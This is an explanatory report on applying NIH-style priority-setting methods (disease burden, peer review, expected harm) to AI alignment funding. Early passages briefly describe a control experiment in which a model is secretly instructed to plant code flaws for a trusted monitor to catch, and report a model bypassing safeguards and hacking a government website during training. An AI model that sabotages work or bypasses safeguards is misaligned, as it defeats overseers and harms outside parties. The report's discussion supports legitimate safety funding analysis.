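# How public research funders' methods would rank AI alignment research

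## What is being ranked, and how public funders rank research

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend, including when those systems become more capable than the people who oversee them. Much of it aims to prevent a catastrophe in which AI systems pursue goals that nobody chose, with enough skill that people cannot stop them. Governments have only recently begun to fund this work. They have funded medical research for far longer and have settled on a few standard methods for deciding what to fund. They compare spending with the harm each disease causes, have experts score proposals, and estimate the returns on research. A funder could apply the same methods to alignment research, but doing so is awkward because nearly all of the harm in question lies in the future.

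### What alignment research is

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project. According to AISI's *Our priority research areas*, the programme will fund research on how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even when the systems attempt them, and on how to design systems that do not attempt such actions.

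Both questions lead to fairly concrete work. In a typical experiment on prevention, researchers give a strong model a programming task and a secret instruction to plant a flaw in the code, then measure how often a weaker, trusted model catches the flaw. On design, Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, highlights "Scientist AI", a project of LawZero, the non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its researchers want to build a system that predicts and explains without pursuing goals of its own, and that could vet the actions other AI systems propose. Another British public funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), takes a mathematical approach. The teams listed in its *Funded projects* include specialists in formal verification, which means proving that software meets a written specification.

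It is hard to separate alignment research from ordinary AI research, because making a system do what its users want is also a commercial developer's main aim. Safety researchers did much of the early work on training models from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Companies then adopted the technique because it made chatbots usable. A funder could classify that work as either alignment or ordinary AI research.

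Public grants raise the same difficulty. The UK government is giving Oxford and University College London £60 million over six years to host labs for fundamental AI research, according to Computer Weekly's *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*. The labs mainly aim to lower costs, improve performance and widen access, but the Oxford lab also plans to develop systems that operate safely, and Jakob Foerster, an Oxford professor, described its aim as AI "better aligned with human needs". Most of this work probably isn't alignment research by AISI's two questions, though some of it is in the everyday sense of the words. Adding the two labs to the Alignment Project, which has about £27 million according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, would more than triple the total.

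Some AI safety research also has little to do with alignment. The grants in AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* fund work to protect the financial markets, hospitals and transport systems where companies are deploying AI. These projects may help society withstand an AI system's failure, but they don't change how the system behaves.

Medical funders rank fields despite the same unclear boundaries. NIH, the main US funder of medical research, explains in its booklet *Setting Research Priorities at the National Institutes of Health* (about 2001) that it makes fewer grants for heart attacks than for cardiac muscle biology and lipid metabolism, on which progress against heart attacks depends. Whether heart attacks look neglected therefore depends on which grants are counted.

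### A harm that has not happened

Alignment research differs from heart research in the evidence about harm, because statisticians can count heart attacks but no AI catastrophe has occurred.

Smaller incidents have happened. In October 2026, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in The Straits Times, reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, had been involved in security incidents during testing, and that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. These incidents are good evidence that AI systems sometimes do what their developers do not want, but poor evidence about the size of the eventual harm, since a hacked website is far less serious than the event that worries alignment researchers and adds almost nothing to a table of deaths and illness.

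Realized burden is harm that has already occurred and been counted. The catastrophe that alignment research aims to prevent has not happened, so its realized burden is zero. Any other figure requires multiplying a guess about the size of the harm by a guess about its probability.

Medical funders sometimes consider future disease burden. The National Academies' *Aligning Investments in Therapeutic Development with Therapeutic Need* (2025) notes that Alzheimer's disease will probably impose a larger burden in the future, which could justify more early-stage research now. Forecasters can project that burden from existing diagnoses and the known ages of the population, but they have no comparable data for an AI catastrophe.

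### Two decisions

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the best-documented public funder of research. It has published its criteria for setting priorities since 1997 and reports its spending by disease, and an outside committee has examined its choices at the request of Congress. Its methods are therefore the obvious ones to borrow. However, NIH does not fund alignment research, because its mission concerns living systems and human health, so it has never had to rank alignment research against research on diseases such as diabetes.

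NIH has a budget of $47.5 billion and pays out more than 80 percent of it as grants, according to WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved* (2026). Two decisions determine where that money goes. One divides the budget among fields. Congress gives each of NIH's 27 institutes and centers an annual budget and a mission, such as cancer or aging, and each institute divides its share among programs. The other decision selects proposals within a field.

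Burden alignment compares each problem's share of research money with its share of total burden. Funders can use it, along with estimates of returns, to divide money among fields, and peer review to select proposals. A funder that confuses these two decisions might wrongly take a field's excellent proposals as proof that the field deserves a larger budget, or its heavy burden as proof that a particular proposal is good.

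In practice, the decisions affect each other. NIH sends proposals to standing panels of experts, called study sections, and mostly funds applications in order of their rating relative to others in the same field. NIH acknowledges that, as a result, having a study section in an area usually guarantees that a few applications in that area will be funded. A field without its own panel has no such guarantee. AISI's Alignment Project gives alignment research something similar through a set-aside, which is money reserved for one purpose, so alignment proposals do not compete with proposals for other work.

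Existing commitments also slow change. When NIH wrote its booklet, its grants ran for four years on average, and only about a quarter of its research project funds were available for new projects in a given year. Even a funder that accepted a completely new ranking of fields would need several years to act on it.

### Three methods

Burden alignment needs a common unit of harm, usually the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. A disease's burden is the number of years people lose by dying early from it, plus the number of years they live with it multiplied by a weight for how disabling it is.

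A hypothetical disease kills 1,000 people a year, each 30 years before they would otherwise have died. Those deaths account for 30,000 DALYs. Another 50,000 people live with the disease for the whole year, and its symptoms have a weight of 0.2 on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is equivalent to death. Their illness adds 10,000 DALYs, for a total of 40,000. If all diseases together cause a million DALYs a year in the country, this one accounts for 4 percent of the burden. A funder that spends 1 percent of its research budget on it gives it a quarter of its proportional share.

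A National Academies committee compared NIH funding with disease burden for 59 disease areas, using 2021 figures. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease, received little money for its burden, while HIV/AIDS received a lot. The committee added that the HIV/AIDS spending may not be excessive if one counts the worldwide burden instead of only the US burden. It suspected that part of the mismatch comes from Congress, which has directed money to certain conditions, and from campaigns by patients' groups. Regressions of funding on burden can test how closely the two match across all diseases at once.

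Peer review starts from a proposal. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes the current procedure. At least three experts write critiques of each application and give it a preliminary score from 1, the best, to 9. The panel generally discusses only the better-scoring half. Every voting member then enters a final score, and NIH averages these scores. According to NIAID, the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases, staff round the average to one decimal place and multiply it by ten, so 1.34 becomes 13. Some applications also receive a percentile, which shows how they rank against others.

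Until recently about half of NIH's institutes and centers set a payline, a cutoff within which they normally funded applications. NIH dropped paylines from January 2026 (NIH, 2025), and directors now weigh the scores against their institutes' priorities and budgets. This gives directors more room to use their judgement about fields when selecting proposals, but the scores still compare proposals within a panel.

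Peer review already works within alignment research. For the first round of the Alignment Project, AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability, and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the full proposals, and 60 applications, at most 7.5 percent, won grants. Medical researchers would find this procedure familiar. Because it would work equally well with a fund of £5 million or £500 million, it cannot be used to decide how large the fund should be.

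To estimate the return on research, an analyst identifies something the research has produced, puts a value on it, decides how much of the credit belongs to the research, and divides that share of the value by the research's cost. Suppose a $100 million program contributes to a treatment that prevents 200 deaths. US agencies commonly value preventing one expected death at about $10 million, which economists call the value of a statistical life, so the benefit is $2 billion. If the program deserves a quarter of the credit, it has returned $500 million, or five dollars for every dollar spent.

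Deciding how much credit research deserves for an outcome is usually the least reliable step. Of 1,213 patented drugs on the US market in 2023, only 45 had any patent that came from federal funding, according to a study cited by a National Academies committee. The same committee cites another study, which suggests that, once basic research is included, NIH invested at least as much as industry in the drugs approved from 2010 to 2019. The first study counts patents and the second counts spending, so an analyst's view of what the public gets for its money would depend heavily on which one they had. Credit is even harder to assign in alignment research, because the best possible result is that something does not happen.

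### The five criteria of 1998

NIH has never claimed to follow any one of these methods alone. In the 1990s some members of Congress complained that its spending did not match the burden of disease, and patients' groups were campaigning for more money for their own conditions. The resulting review was the Institute of Medicine's *Scientific Opportunities and Public Needs* (1998). Its committee broadly endorsed five criteria that NIH had published the year before:

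- public health needs, meaning how common, severe and costly a disorder is;
- the scientific quality of the research, which NIH judges by peer review;
- scientific opportunity, meaning whether a field has promising lines of work and enough qualified people to pursue them;
- portfolio diversification, or spreading money along a broad front because nobody can predict where discoveries will come;
- infrastructure, which includes training, equipment and buildings.

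Burden alignment measures only the first of these, and NIH warned against relying on a single number even for that. It listed six possible indicators of need: the number of people with a disease, the deaths it causes, the disability it produces, how much it shortens a normal life, its economic and social costs, and the urgency of controlling its spread. Funding by number of patients would favor the common cold over childhood cancer, and funding by deaths would neglect arthritis and mental illness. All six indicators apply only to a disease that already exists, so switching between them would not help with a hazard that has yet to cause its main harm.

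It is less clear how alignment research would rank on scientific opportunity. NIH considers extra spending wasteful where a field lacks promising approaches or enough qualified investigators. The call for applications in AISI's *The Alignment Project* invites researchers "who may have never considered this topic before", which is a reasonable way to enlarge the field but also implies that it is small. The 800 applications show that plenty of people are willing to do the work, but not how many could do it well. As for infrastructure, AISI can offer its grantees cloud computing alongside their money.

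NIH has no formula for combining these criteria. The National Academies' *Criteria for Priority Setting*, a chapter of the 1998 report, covers how money is divided among programs, not how individual proposals are chosen. The committee noted that NIH had not described how it combined its indicators of need, or how it balanced need against scientific opportunity. It recommended better data on disease burden, but accepted that there would never be a simple relationship between burden and funding, because some problems are riper for research than others. NIH (2026) lists much the same criteria today: scientific merit, scientific opportunity, public health needs, each institute's priorities, and portfolio balance. It still assigns them no weights, and the institute directors decide how much each one counts.

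## Ranking by harm already recorded

Because NIH assigns no weights to its criteria, researchers have used its spending to estimate how much the burden of disease affects its funding. Anyone with a burden figure for AI could use the same method to work out how much funding alignment research would receive.

### How the comparison works

An analyst takes the diseases that have both a burden figure and a spending figure, plots spending against burden, and fits a straight line to the points. The burden figures, in DALYs, usually come from the Global Burden of Disease database, and the spending figures from NIH's reports of spending by disease. A disease above the line gets more money than its burden predicts, and one below it gets less.

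Most studies plot the logarithms of both figures, because a few diseases are so much larger than the rest that they would otherwise decide where the line goes. The line then has the form

log(funding) = a + b × log(DALYs)

where *a* sets the general level of spending and *b* is the elasticity, the percentage by which funding changes when burden changes by one percent. If *b* were 1, funding would be proportional to burden. Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, estimated it at 0.546 for 46 diseases in 2019. Doubling a disease's burden therefore goes with only about 1.46 times the money, and small diseases get more per DALY than large ones.

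Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) caused about 5 million DALYs in the United States that year. A line with this slope through the middle of the study's figures gives roughly $700 million in NIH spending for a burden of that size, but NIH spent $112 million on COPD. Diabetes caused 4.46 million DALYs, for which the line gives about $660 million, but NIH spent $1,099 million.

The line accounted for 29% of the variation in funding between diseases (R² = 0.29), so more than two thirds of it had some other source.

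### What the studies found

Cary Gross, Gerard Anderson and Neil Powe published the best-known early study in 1999, comparing NIH's 1996 funding for 29 conditions with the burden of each in 1994. DALYs accounted for 39 percent of the variation in funding. Deaths accounted for much less, and the number of people who had a disease showed no relation to its funding.

Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues (2011), in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease*, repeated the analysis a decade later, after the Institute of Medicine's 1998 review. Disease burden now explained 33 percent of the variation in funding, less than before. AIDS received about $2.5 billion more than its burden predicted, and depression $719 million less. Adding the income of charities devoted to each disease raised the explained share to 41 percent. Projected burden for 2015 and 2030 predicted funding no better than current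 burden did, although it should have if NIH had been planning around future harm.

Ballreich and colleagues, who included all three researchers from the 1999 study, added past funding to the regression. Funding in 2008 accounted for 88 percent of the variation in funding in 2019, about three times as much as burden did, and burden was no longer statistically significant once past funding was included. Diseases whose burden had grown did not reliably get larger funding increases, as the correlation between change in burden and change in funding was 0.08.

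The loss of significance doesn't establish that NIH ignores changes in burden, because the regression included burden in both 2008 and 2019, which are nearly the same numbers for most diseases. Adding the other variables barely changed the estimated effect of 2019 burden (from 0.546 to 0.554) but more than tripled its standard error, as usually happens when a regression includes two closely correlated variables. The 0.08 correlation is more direct evidence that NIH responds weakly to changes in burden.

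*Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding* (Nimgaonkar, Mughal and colleagues, 2022) found an R² of 0.31 for 38 disease categories in 2017, close to the earlier results. But *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024) compared funding for 27 conditions with five measures of burden, in 13 years between 1994 and 2019, and found R² values below 0.03 in most comparisons. Excluding HIV/AIDS improved the fit for DALYs, but R² still averaged only 0.13, and the fit worsened after 2016.

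Two other studies suggest that NIH is more responsive to disease burden. Sampat, Buterbaugh and Perl (2013), in *The Milbank Quarterly*, compared 2008 funding for 107 diseases with deaths and hospital stays and found a strong, statistically significant relationship. Clinical trial grants seemed to follow burden more closely than other grants did. The researchers suggest that these grants give Congress and patients' groups a way to press for particular diseases without redirecting basic science. Cabral, Gardenghi and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare Innovation Across the Racial Divide*, followed 96 diseases from 2000 to 2019 and found that one percent more deaths was associated with 0.25 percent more NIH funding, after controlling for medical spending and the volume of published research.

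### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of scale. Carter and Gevorkian used each disease's percentage share of money and burden without taking logs. On that scale, diseases with very large budgets have a very large influence on the result. One is HIV/AIDS, on which NIH spends about $3 billion a year and which causes 0.4 percent of the US burden.

Figures from Ballreich and colleagues show the effect within one set of diseases. With logs, R² is 0.29. Without logs, the correlation between funding and burden in the same year is 0.34, an R² of about 0.11. Leaving out HIV/AIDS raises that R² to about 0.23. HIV/AIDS and Alzheimer's disease together account for about half of the variation in funding between diseases in plain dollars, but about an eighth in logs.

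Both scales are valid. Logs are better for finding out whether larger burdens tend to attract more money, and the data show that they do, loosely. A member of Congress might instead want to know whether most of the money goes where most of the harm is. Plain dollars come closer to answering that question, and they show that it doesn't really.

A "responsive" relationship can also be statistically strong, meaning chance is unlikely to explain it, and still be far from proportional. Cabral and colleagues estimate that a disease that kills twice as many people gets about 19 percent more NIH money. Sampat and colleagues also studied 107 diseases, which makes a real but modest relationship easier to detect than it is with 27.

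The spending data are also imprecise. NIH doesn't expressly budget by category, according to its *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026). Software assigns funded projects to 332 areas by searching their text for listed terms, and one project can count toward several areas. Researchers can influence the totals through what they write. Carter and Gevorkian note that when Congress sharply raised spending on Alzheimer's disease, some researchers added mentions of the disease to grants that had little to do with it. A category for alignment research would be at least as easy to stretch, because much of the work overlaps with ordinary AI development.

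The studies agree that funding is somewhat related to burden, with an elasticity well below 1, and much more strongly related to past funding, which is enough agreement for ranking a new field.

### What AI has done so far

The Global Burden of Disease database has no entry for AI, so an analyst would have to build a figure from other records.

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of reports of harm involving AI systems, mostly from the press. One entry may describe a fake video of a politician and the next a fatal car crash, so the number of entries can't be converted into years of healthy life lost. The number also rises when journalists take more interest in the subject.

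Deaths are easier to convert into DALYs. Several American families have sued chatbot companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, alleging that conversations with a chatbot contributed to a relative's suicide. These are allegations, and suicide rarely has a single cause. But if 20 such deaths occurred in a year, each person lost 60 years of life, and the analyst attributed every death to the chatbot, the total would be 1,200 DALYs. That is about 0.06 percent of the 1.9 million DALYs that Ballreich and colleagues list for self-harm in the United States in 2019. The database would already have counted these deaths as self-harm, so an analyst would have to reclassify them or count them twice.

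Some of these harms may also fall outside alignment. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal user is doing something its developer did not intend, so these deaths can reasonably be counted as alignment failures. But a voice-cloning system used for fraud does what its user wants, so alignment research in the sense used here would not have prevented the fraud.

The 2026 break-ins by AI agents during testing are closer to what alignment researchers worry about, but they add nothing to the burden. There are no reports that anyone died or fell ill, and DALYs don't measure the money and staff time lost to such incidents.

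### The formula at zero

The catastrophe itself has a recorded burden of zero DALYs. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the formula cannot place the catastrophe on the graph, either above or below the line.

The ways around this don't help. The formula can be rewritten without logs, as a constant multiplied by DALYs to the power of 0.546, but it then gives zero dollars for zero DALYs. Gillum and colleagues also fitted a version in which a disease with no burden had to receive no money, to imitate a funder that allocates strictly by burden. It produced much the same results as their main model for real diseases, but it also allocates nothing to a hazard like this one.

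Statisticians sometimes add a small number to every observation before taking logs, so that zeros can stay in the data. For a field with zero DALYs, that number would determine the budget. Scaling down from diabetes with the 0.546 elasticity gives about $257,000 for a field with 1 DALY and about $11 million for a field with 1,000. Adding either 1 or 1,000 would barely affect the diseases already in the data, the smallest of which has about 25,000 DALYs, so there is no reason in the data to prefer one over the other.

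Some studies exclude such hazards from the start. Cabral and colleagues included only diseases that kill more than 40 Americans a year.

NIH funds malaria research even though few people catch the disease in the United States. Ballreich and colleagues list $196 million in NIH malaria funding for 2019, but their burden table has no row for the disease. This spending is still consistent with ranking by recorded harm, because malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year in other countries. A funder that counts harm abroad would find a large recorded burden for malaria, but an AI catastrophe has no recorded burden anywhere.

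### A small burden, worked through

A funder could decide to count only the harm that AI has already done. For this calculation, we assume, rather than estimate, a burden of 10,000 DALYs a year in the United States. That is equivalent to 200 deaths, each 50 years early, and is large enough to include a lot of harm that never reaches a court.

The simplest rule is to pay the average. Ballreich and colleagues give $23,680 million in funding and 75.7 million DALYs for their diseases in 2019, or $313 per DALY. Multiplied by 10,000, that is about $3.1 million. (The individual rows of their burden table add up to only about 69.2 million DALYs, after correcting what seems to be a missing digit for oral disorders. That would make the average $342 and the total $3.4 million.)

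The elasticity rule starts from a known disease and scales down:

1. Divide the burdens: 10,000 / 4,461,171 = 0.00224.
2. Raise the result to the power of the elasticity: 0.00224^0.546 = 0.0358.
3. Multiply by what NIH spent on diabetes: 0.0358 × $1,099 million = about $39 million.

The elasticity rule gives alignment research more than twelve times as much as the average rule because it gives more per DALY to smaller burdens. At $39 million, the field gets about $3,900 per DALY, compared with $246 for diabetes.

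Starting from diabetes is arbitrary, though, and it builds diabetes's above-average funding into the result. The same three steps give under $4 million starting from COPD and nearly $400 million starting from HIV/AIDS. Using the middle of the fitted line avoids that choice and gives about $24 million.

| Rule | Sum for 10,000 DALYs |
|---|---|
| Average spending per DALY, Ballreich and colleagues | $3 million |
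| Same study's elasticity, from the middle of the line | $24 million |
| Same study's elasticity, scaled from diabetes | $39 million |
| Line fitted by Gillum and colleagues, 2006 | $61 million |
| What NIH spent on tuberculosis in 2006 | $150 million |

The last two rows are based on tuberculosis, which caused about 10,000 DALYs in North America in Gillum and colleagues' data. NIH spent $89 million more on it than their line predicted. Their line is higher partly because they corrected for the effect of taking logs. Without that correction, the line would predict the funding of a typical disease rather than average funding.

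All the calculations based on the 2019 study extrapolate below the smallest burdens in its data, which are 25,031 DALYs for tuberculosis and 29,282 for Hodgkin lymphoma. NIH spent $488 million on tuberculosis and $12 million on Hodgkin lymphoma, a fortyfold difference despite their similar burdens. Because the diseases scatter so widely around the line, a 95 percent range for a disease with 10,000 DALYs runs from under $2 million to about $350 million. The table's $3 million and $39 million both fall well within that range, and the data give little reason to choose between them.

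The line describes NIH's past decisions, which reflect lobbying, habit and acts of Congress. A funder that scales from it copies those decisions, which is a reasonable way to be consistent but does not justify the resulting sum. The average rule is closer to a principle, since it treats each lost year of health equally, but NIH has never followed it. Expected burden, which multiplies possible harm by its probability, would replace the 10,000 with a figure that might be much larger.

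### The weight of past funding

For a field that is new to a funder, the 88 percent matters more than the 29 percent. Ballreich and colleagues' regression on past funding alone has an elasticity of 0.958, so a field with one percent more money in 2008 had 0.958 percent more in 2019. If one field had 100 times the funding of another, the ratio eleven years later would be about 82 to 1, and at that rate it would take more than 40 years to narrow to 50 to 1. This ignores everything that can happen to an individual field, but it shows roughly how slowly funding evens out on its own. A field with no past funding also can't be placed on the graph, for the same reason as a hazard with no burden.

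Age seems to help whole organizations as well. Frank Lichtenberg compared NIH's institutes and centers in 1998 and found a correlation of 0.64 between an institute's age and the logarithm of its budget. Older institutes may cover larger diseases, so age need not be the cause. But Ballreich and colleagues think the people matter, because NIH staff and medical school researchers have spent their careers on particular diseases and have reason to argue for continuing that work. They doubt that scientific opportunity can explain the pattern, because it would have to favor the same diseases decade after decade.

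Burden alignment can also make successful research look overfunded. Deaths from HIV/AIDS in the United States fell from about 45,000 in 1995 to 7,000 in 2013, which Nimgaonkar and colleagues attribute largely to drugs that came out of heavy research spending. HIV/AIDS is now the standard example of a disease that gets too much funding for its burden. Gillum and colleagues similarly found that conditions around birth came to look generously funded mainly because their DALYs had fallen by 55 percent in a decade. Neither comparison counts the deaths that the research prevented. Preventing deaths would be the whole benefit of alignment research, so it would look overfunded in every year in which it succeeded. Coronavirus research before 2020 similarly had little recorded burden to set against its cost.

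Funding for a field does sometimes rise sharply. Congress decided to raise spending on Alzheimer's disease and other dementias, which went from $530 million in 2008 to $2,398 million in 2019, in constant dollars, while their share of the national disease burden rose by only about 4 percent. HIV/AIDS was new in the 1980s and got its own funding process, separate from the rest of NIH's budget, as it became the leading cause of death among Americans aged 25 to 44. In both cases the money came through a decision made outside the ordinary process, and large numbers of people were already ill.

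## Replacing recorded harm with expected harm

To price flood insurance for a house that has never flooded, insurers multiply the size of each possible loss by its yearly probability and add up the results. Expected burden applies the same calculation to deaths and illness. The result is in deaths or DALYs a year, so an analyst can put it in the same table as diabetes or lung disease.

### The exceedance curve

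Most hazards come in many sizes, and small events are far more common than large ones, so one probability is not enough to describe them. An exceedance curve gives, for each level of severity, the yearly probability of an event at least that severe. The table shows one for an invented hazard that occurs at most once a year.

| Deaths in the event | Yearly probability of exactly this event | Yearly probability of at least this many deaths | Average gap | Expected deaths a year |
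|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 11.1% | 9 years | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 1.1% | 91 years | 1,000 |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 years | 10,000 |

The "at least" column gives the exceedance curve. Multiplying each event's deaths by its own probability and adding the results gives 11,100 expected deaths a year, which equals the area under the curve. The rarest event accounts for 90 percent of these deaths.

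The figure of 11,100 deaths is a yearly average, and no single year will have exactly that number. The invented hazard kills nobody in about 89 years out of 100. The average gap between events can also mislead, because a 1,000-year event can happen next year. For planning over a longer period, the chance of at least one event in y years is 1 − (1 − p)^y, where p is the yearly probability. The invented hazard has a 1.1 percent chance each year of killing at least 100,000 people, which becomes about 24 percent over 25 years.

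### Expected deaths from pandemics

Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018) estimated in *Pandemic risk* that influenza pandemics kill an average of 720,000 people a year. In their historical data, which went back to the 1700s, six pandemics each killed between 0.03 and 0.08 percent of the world's population, equivalent to 2 to 6 million people in 2017. The 1918 pandemic killed at least 1.1 percent, and a modelling exercise for the insurance industry had put the yearly risk of another on that scale at 0.5 to 1 percent. They fitted a smooth exceedance curve, which gives the yearly probability that deaths exceed a given level, to figures of this kind and used it to calculate the average number of deaths per year. Severe pandemics accounted for about 95 percent of the expected deaths.

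Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, simulated outbreaks of influenza and new coronaviruses instead. Each simulated outbreak runs as follows:

1. The program draws the properties of a new virus at random from ranges in the scientific literature. With influenza, each case at first infects between 1 and 3 other people, and the virus kills between 0.017 and 29 percent of those it infects.
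2. It picks the place where the virus passes from animals to people, using maps of where this is most likely. For influenza, Asia has a 34 percent chance.
3. It adds one infected person to a model of the world's population, divided into thousands of local groups that flights and commuting connect. Each simulated day, chance decides who catches the virus, who goes to hospital, who recovers and who dies.
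4. Governments respond. Each country has a preparedness score from 0 to 100, which affects how soon it acts to slow the spread. An influenza vaccine arrives after 180 days at the earliest.
5. The run ends when nobody is infected, and the program records the deaths.

The researchers used the historical record to set how often outbreaks start in their simulation. The gap between influenza pandemics, for example, ranges from 5 to 135 years. They simulated 100,000 versions of next year and ranked them by deaths to get the exceedance curve, which shows the yearly probability of at least a given number of deaths. The 1,000th worst year had 68 million deaths, so the probability of at least that many is 1,000 in 100,000, or 1 percent.

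They later published the work as a chapter of the reference series *Disease Control Priorities*, where Madhav and colleagues give these points on the curve:

| Yearly probability | Deaths worldwide, at least |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,400 |
| 5% | 5.6 million |
| 2% | 35 million |
| 1% | 68 million |
| 0.1% | 220 million |

The simulated outbreaks kill an average of 2.5 million people a year, about 71,000 of them in the United States. Influenza causes about 1.6 million of the deaths and coronaviruses 890,000. A pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19, which had 6.5 million reported deaths by the end of 2022, has a probability of 2 to 3 percent a year, or 40 to 53 percent over 25 years. The 1.4 percent of simulated outbreaks that kill more than 50 million people account for 68 percent of all the deaths.

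The new average is about three and a half times the earlier one, even though Dean Jamison worked on both studies. Roughly half of the increase comes from adding coronaviruses, and the rest comes from the influenza estimate, which more than doubled.

### Objections to the pandemic average

One detailed criticism is *When models and reality clash* (2024), written for New Zealand's Royal Commission on COVID-19 by REPPARE, a University of Leeds project that reassesses the evidence behind pandemic spending. REPPARE concludes that the 2.5 million figure is much too high, and that a funder who relied on it would take money from diseases with a known burden.

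Events rarer than once in a lifetime can produce a yearly average this high for any hazard whose worst events are bad enough, including the invented hazard above. REPPARE treats this as an anomaly, and that part of its case is mistaken.

REPPARE's point about the historical record is better. Simulated pandemics with more than 100 million deaths supply 45 percent of the average, and REPPARE says that nothing so deadly may have occurred in the past 500 years. Madhav and colleagues give such an event a yearly probability of 0.6 percent. At that rate, the chance of a century without one is about 55 percent, but the chance of 500 years without one is only about 5 percent. Such a gap would be evidence against the curve if the record were clear. However, the 1918 pandemic may count as such an event, because the researchers' own estimates of its deaths, scaled to today's population, range from 87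 million to 433 million. Viruses also spread more slowly before air travel, so 500 years of history may understate the present risk.

The strongest objection is that treatment has improved. Most of the people who died in 1918 probably died of bacterial infections that followed the influenza, and doctors can now treat many of those with antibiotics. The simulations allow for vaccines and control measures, but one of the four studies behind the 29 percent upper limit on influenza's death rate dates from 1932. The researchers tested how each assumption affected infections but not deaths, so the test doesn't show how much of the 2.5 million depends on old death rates. Outsiders can't easily check, because much of the data and model code is proprietary. Most of the researchers work or have worked for Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company.

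REPPARE also objects to including COVID-19, because the simulations are meant to leave out laboratory accidents and scientists still dispute whether the virus came from one. The virus's origin matters a great deal for prevention, since measures to stop viruses passing from animals to people would not stop a leak. It matters less to a funder who only wants the total risk, which includes deaths from leaked viruses.

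Finally, REPPARE criticizes the use of deaths instead of years of life lost. Combining the simulated deaths in each age group with a standard life table gives about 103 million DALYs a year worldwide, or 42 years per death. REPPARE notes that adults aged 20 to 39 account for the most deaths in the simulation, although COVID-19 mostly killed older people. If the average loss were 15 years per death instead, the total would be under 40 million DALYs, nearly two thirds lower for the same number of deaths.

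The published chapter does not mention REPPARE, but the researchers had already defended the average in an article for the Center for Global Development, which published the 2023 paper. They conceded that the figure might look too high and that a typical year would have far fewer deaths, but argued that people keep underestimating the risk because they leave out rare, severe pandemics. They also regard 2.5 million as a lower bound, because the simulations omit deliberate attacks, laboratory accidents, unknown pathogens, and deaths after a pandemic virus becomes seasonal. The simulations do omit these, but that doesn't answer the point about antibiotics.

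### Why a heavy tail makes the average unstable

A distribution has a heavy tail when rare, very large events account for most of the total. Suppose a historian has a hundred years of records for the invented hazard. There is a 90 percent chance that the records contain no event with 10 million deaths, and the recorded average will then be about 1,100 deaths a year. If they contain one such event, the average will be about 101,000. The true average is 11,100, so the historian's estimate will be either about a tenth of the true figure or about nine times too high.

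The curve that Fan and colleagues fitted has roughly this form:

r(s) = (1 + 3s/μ)^(−4/3)

Here r(s) is the yearly probability of a pandemic that kills at least s people in every 10,000, and μ is the average yearly number of deaths per 10,000, which is close to 1. Among large pandemics, those with ten times as many deaths are about 21 times rarer. Each tenfold band of severity therefore adds nearly half as much to the average as the band below it. With a thin-tailed curve, such as an exponential one, the contributions of higher bands would soon shrink to almost nothing.

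An exponent of 4/3 also means that the average is finite but the variance is infinite. Halving the error in an estimated average therefore takes about sixteen times as many observations, compared with four times as many for ordinary data, and only a few pandemics occur each century.

The average annual death toll from past pandemics depends heavily on whether the count includes the 1918 pandemic. Scaled to today's population, the 1957 and 1968 influenza pandemics and the first two years of COVID-19 killed roughly 20 million people, or about 190,000 a year over the 107 years from 1918 to 2024. Adding the 1918 pandemic raises the average to about 1 million a year with the low estimate of its deaths, and about 4 million with the high one. Starting the count in 1918 pushes the average up because the period begins with its worst event, while starting in 1920 leaves that event out entirely. Fan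 and colleagues point out that even the usual minimum of 20 million deaths for the 1918 pandemic is implausibly low, since about 14 million people died in India alone, which had 18 percent of the world's population.

Simulation fills in the missing events, but its results are sensitive to small differences. In one of the outbreaks that Madhav and colleagues describe, the virus starts in Canada, each case at first infects 1.68 others, and 12 million people die. In another, it starts in Turkey, each case at first infects 1.72 others, and 83 million die. The second virus kills 4.5 percent of those infected, compared with 1.7 percent for the first. Control measures also reduce spread to just below one new infection per case in the first outbreak, but leave it just above one in the second.

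The researchers give no margin of error for the 2.5 million. Resampling their simulated years produced a narrow range, but it reflected only random variation within their model, and they thought publishing it would suggest false precision.

An average this uncertain can still be useful for setting a budget, because errors in it change the funding much less than the ranking. At 42 years per death, the 71,000 expected American deaths from pandemics come to about 3 million DALYs a year, which places pandemics between self-harm (1.9 million) and diabetes (4.46 million). If the true figure were three times as large, pandemics would rank well above diabetes. But with the elasticity of 0.546 from NIH's past spending, tripling the burden would raise the funding by only about 82 percent.

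### Who has used expected burden

Engineers have long used exceedance probabilities. Madhav and colleagues note that bridge designers often plan for wind loads with a 2 percent yearly probability, and that builders of high-risk levees may plan for floods with a 0.1 percent probability.

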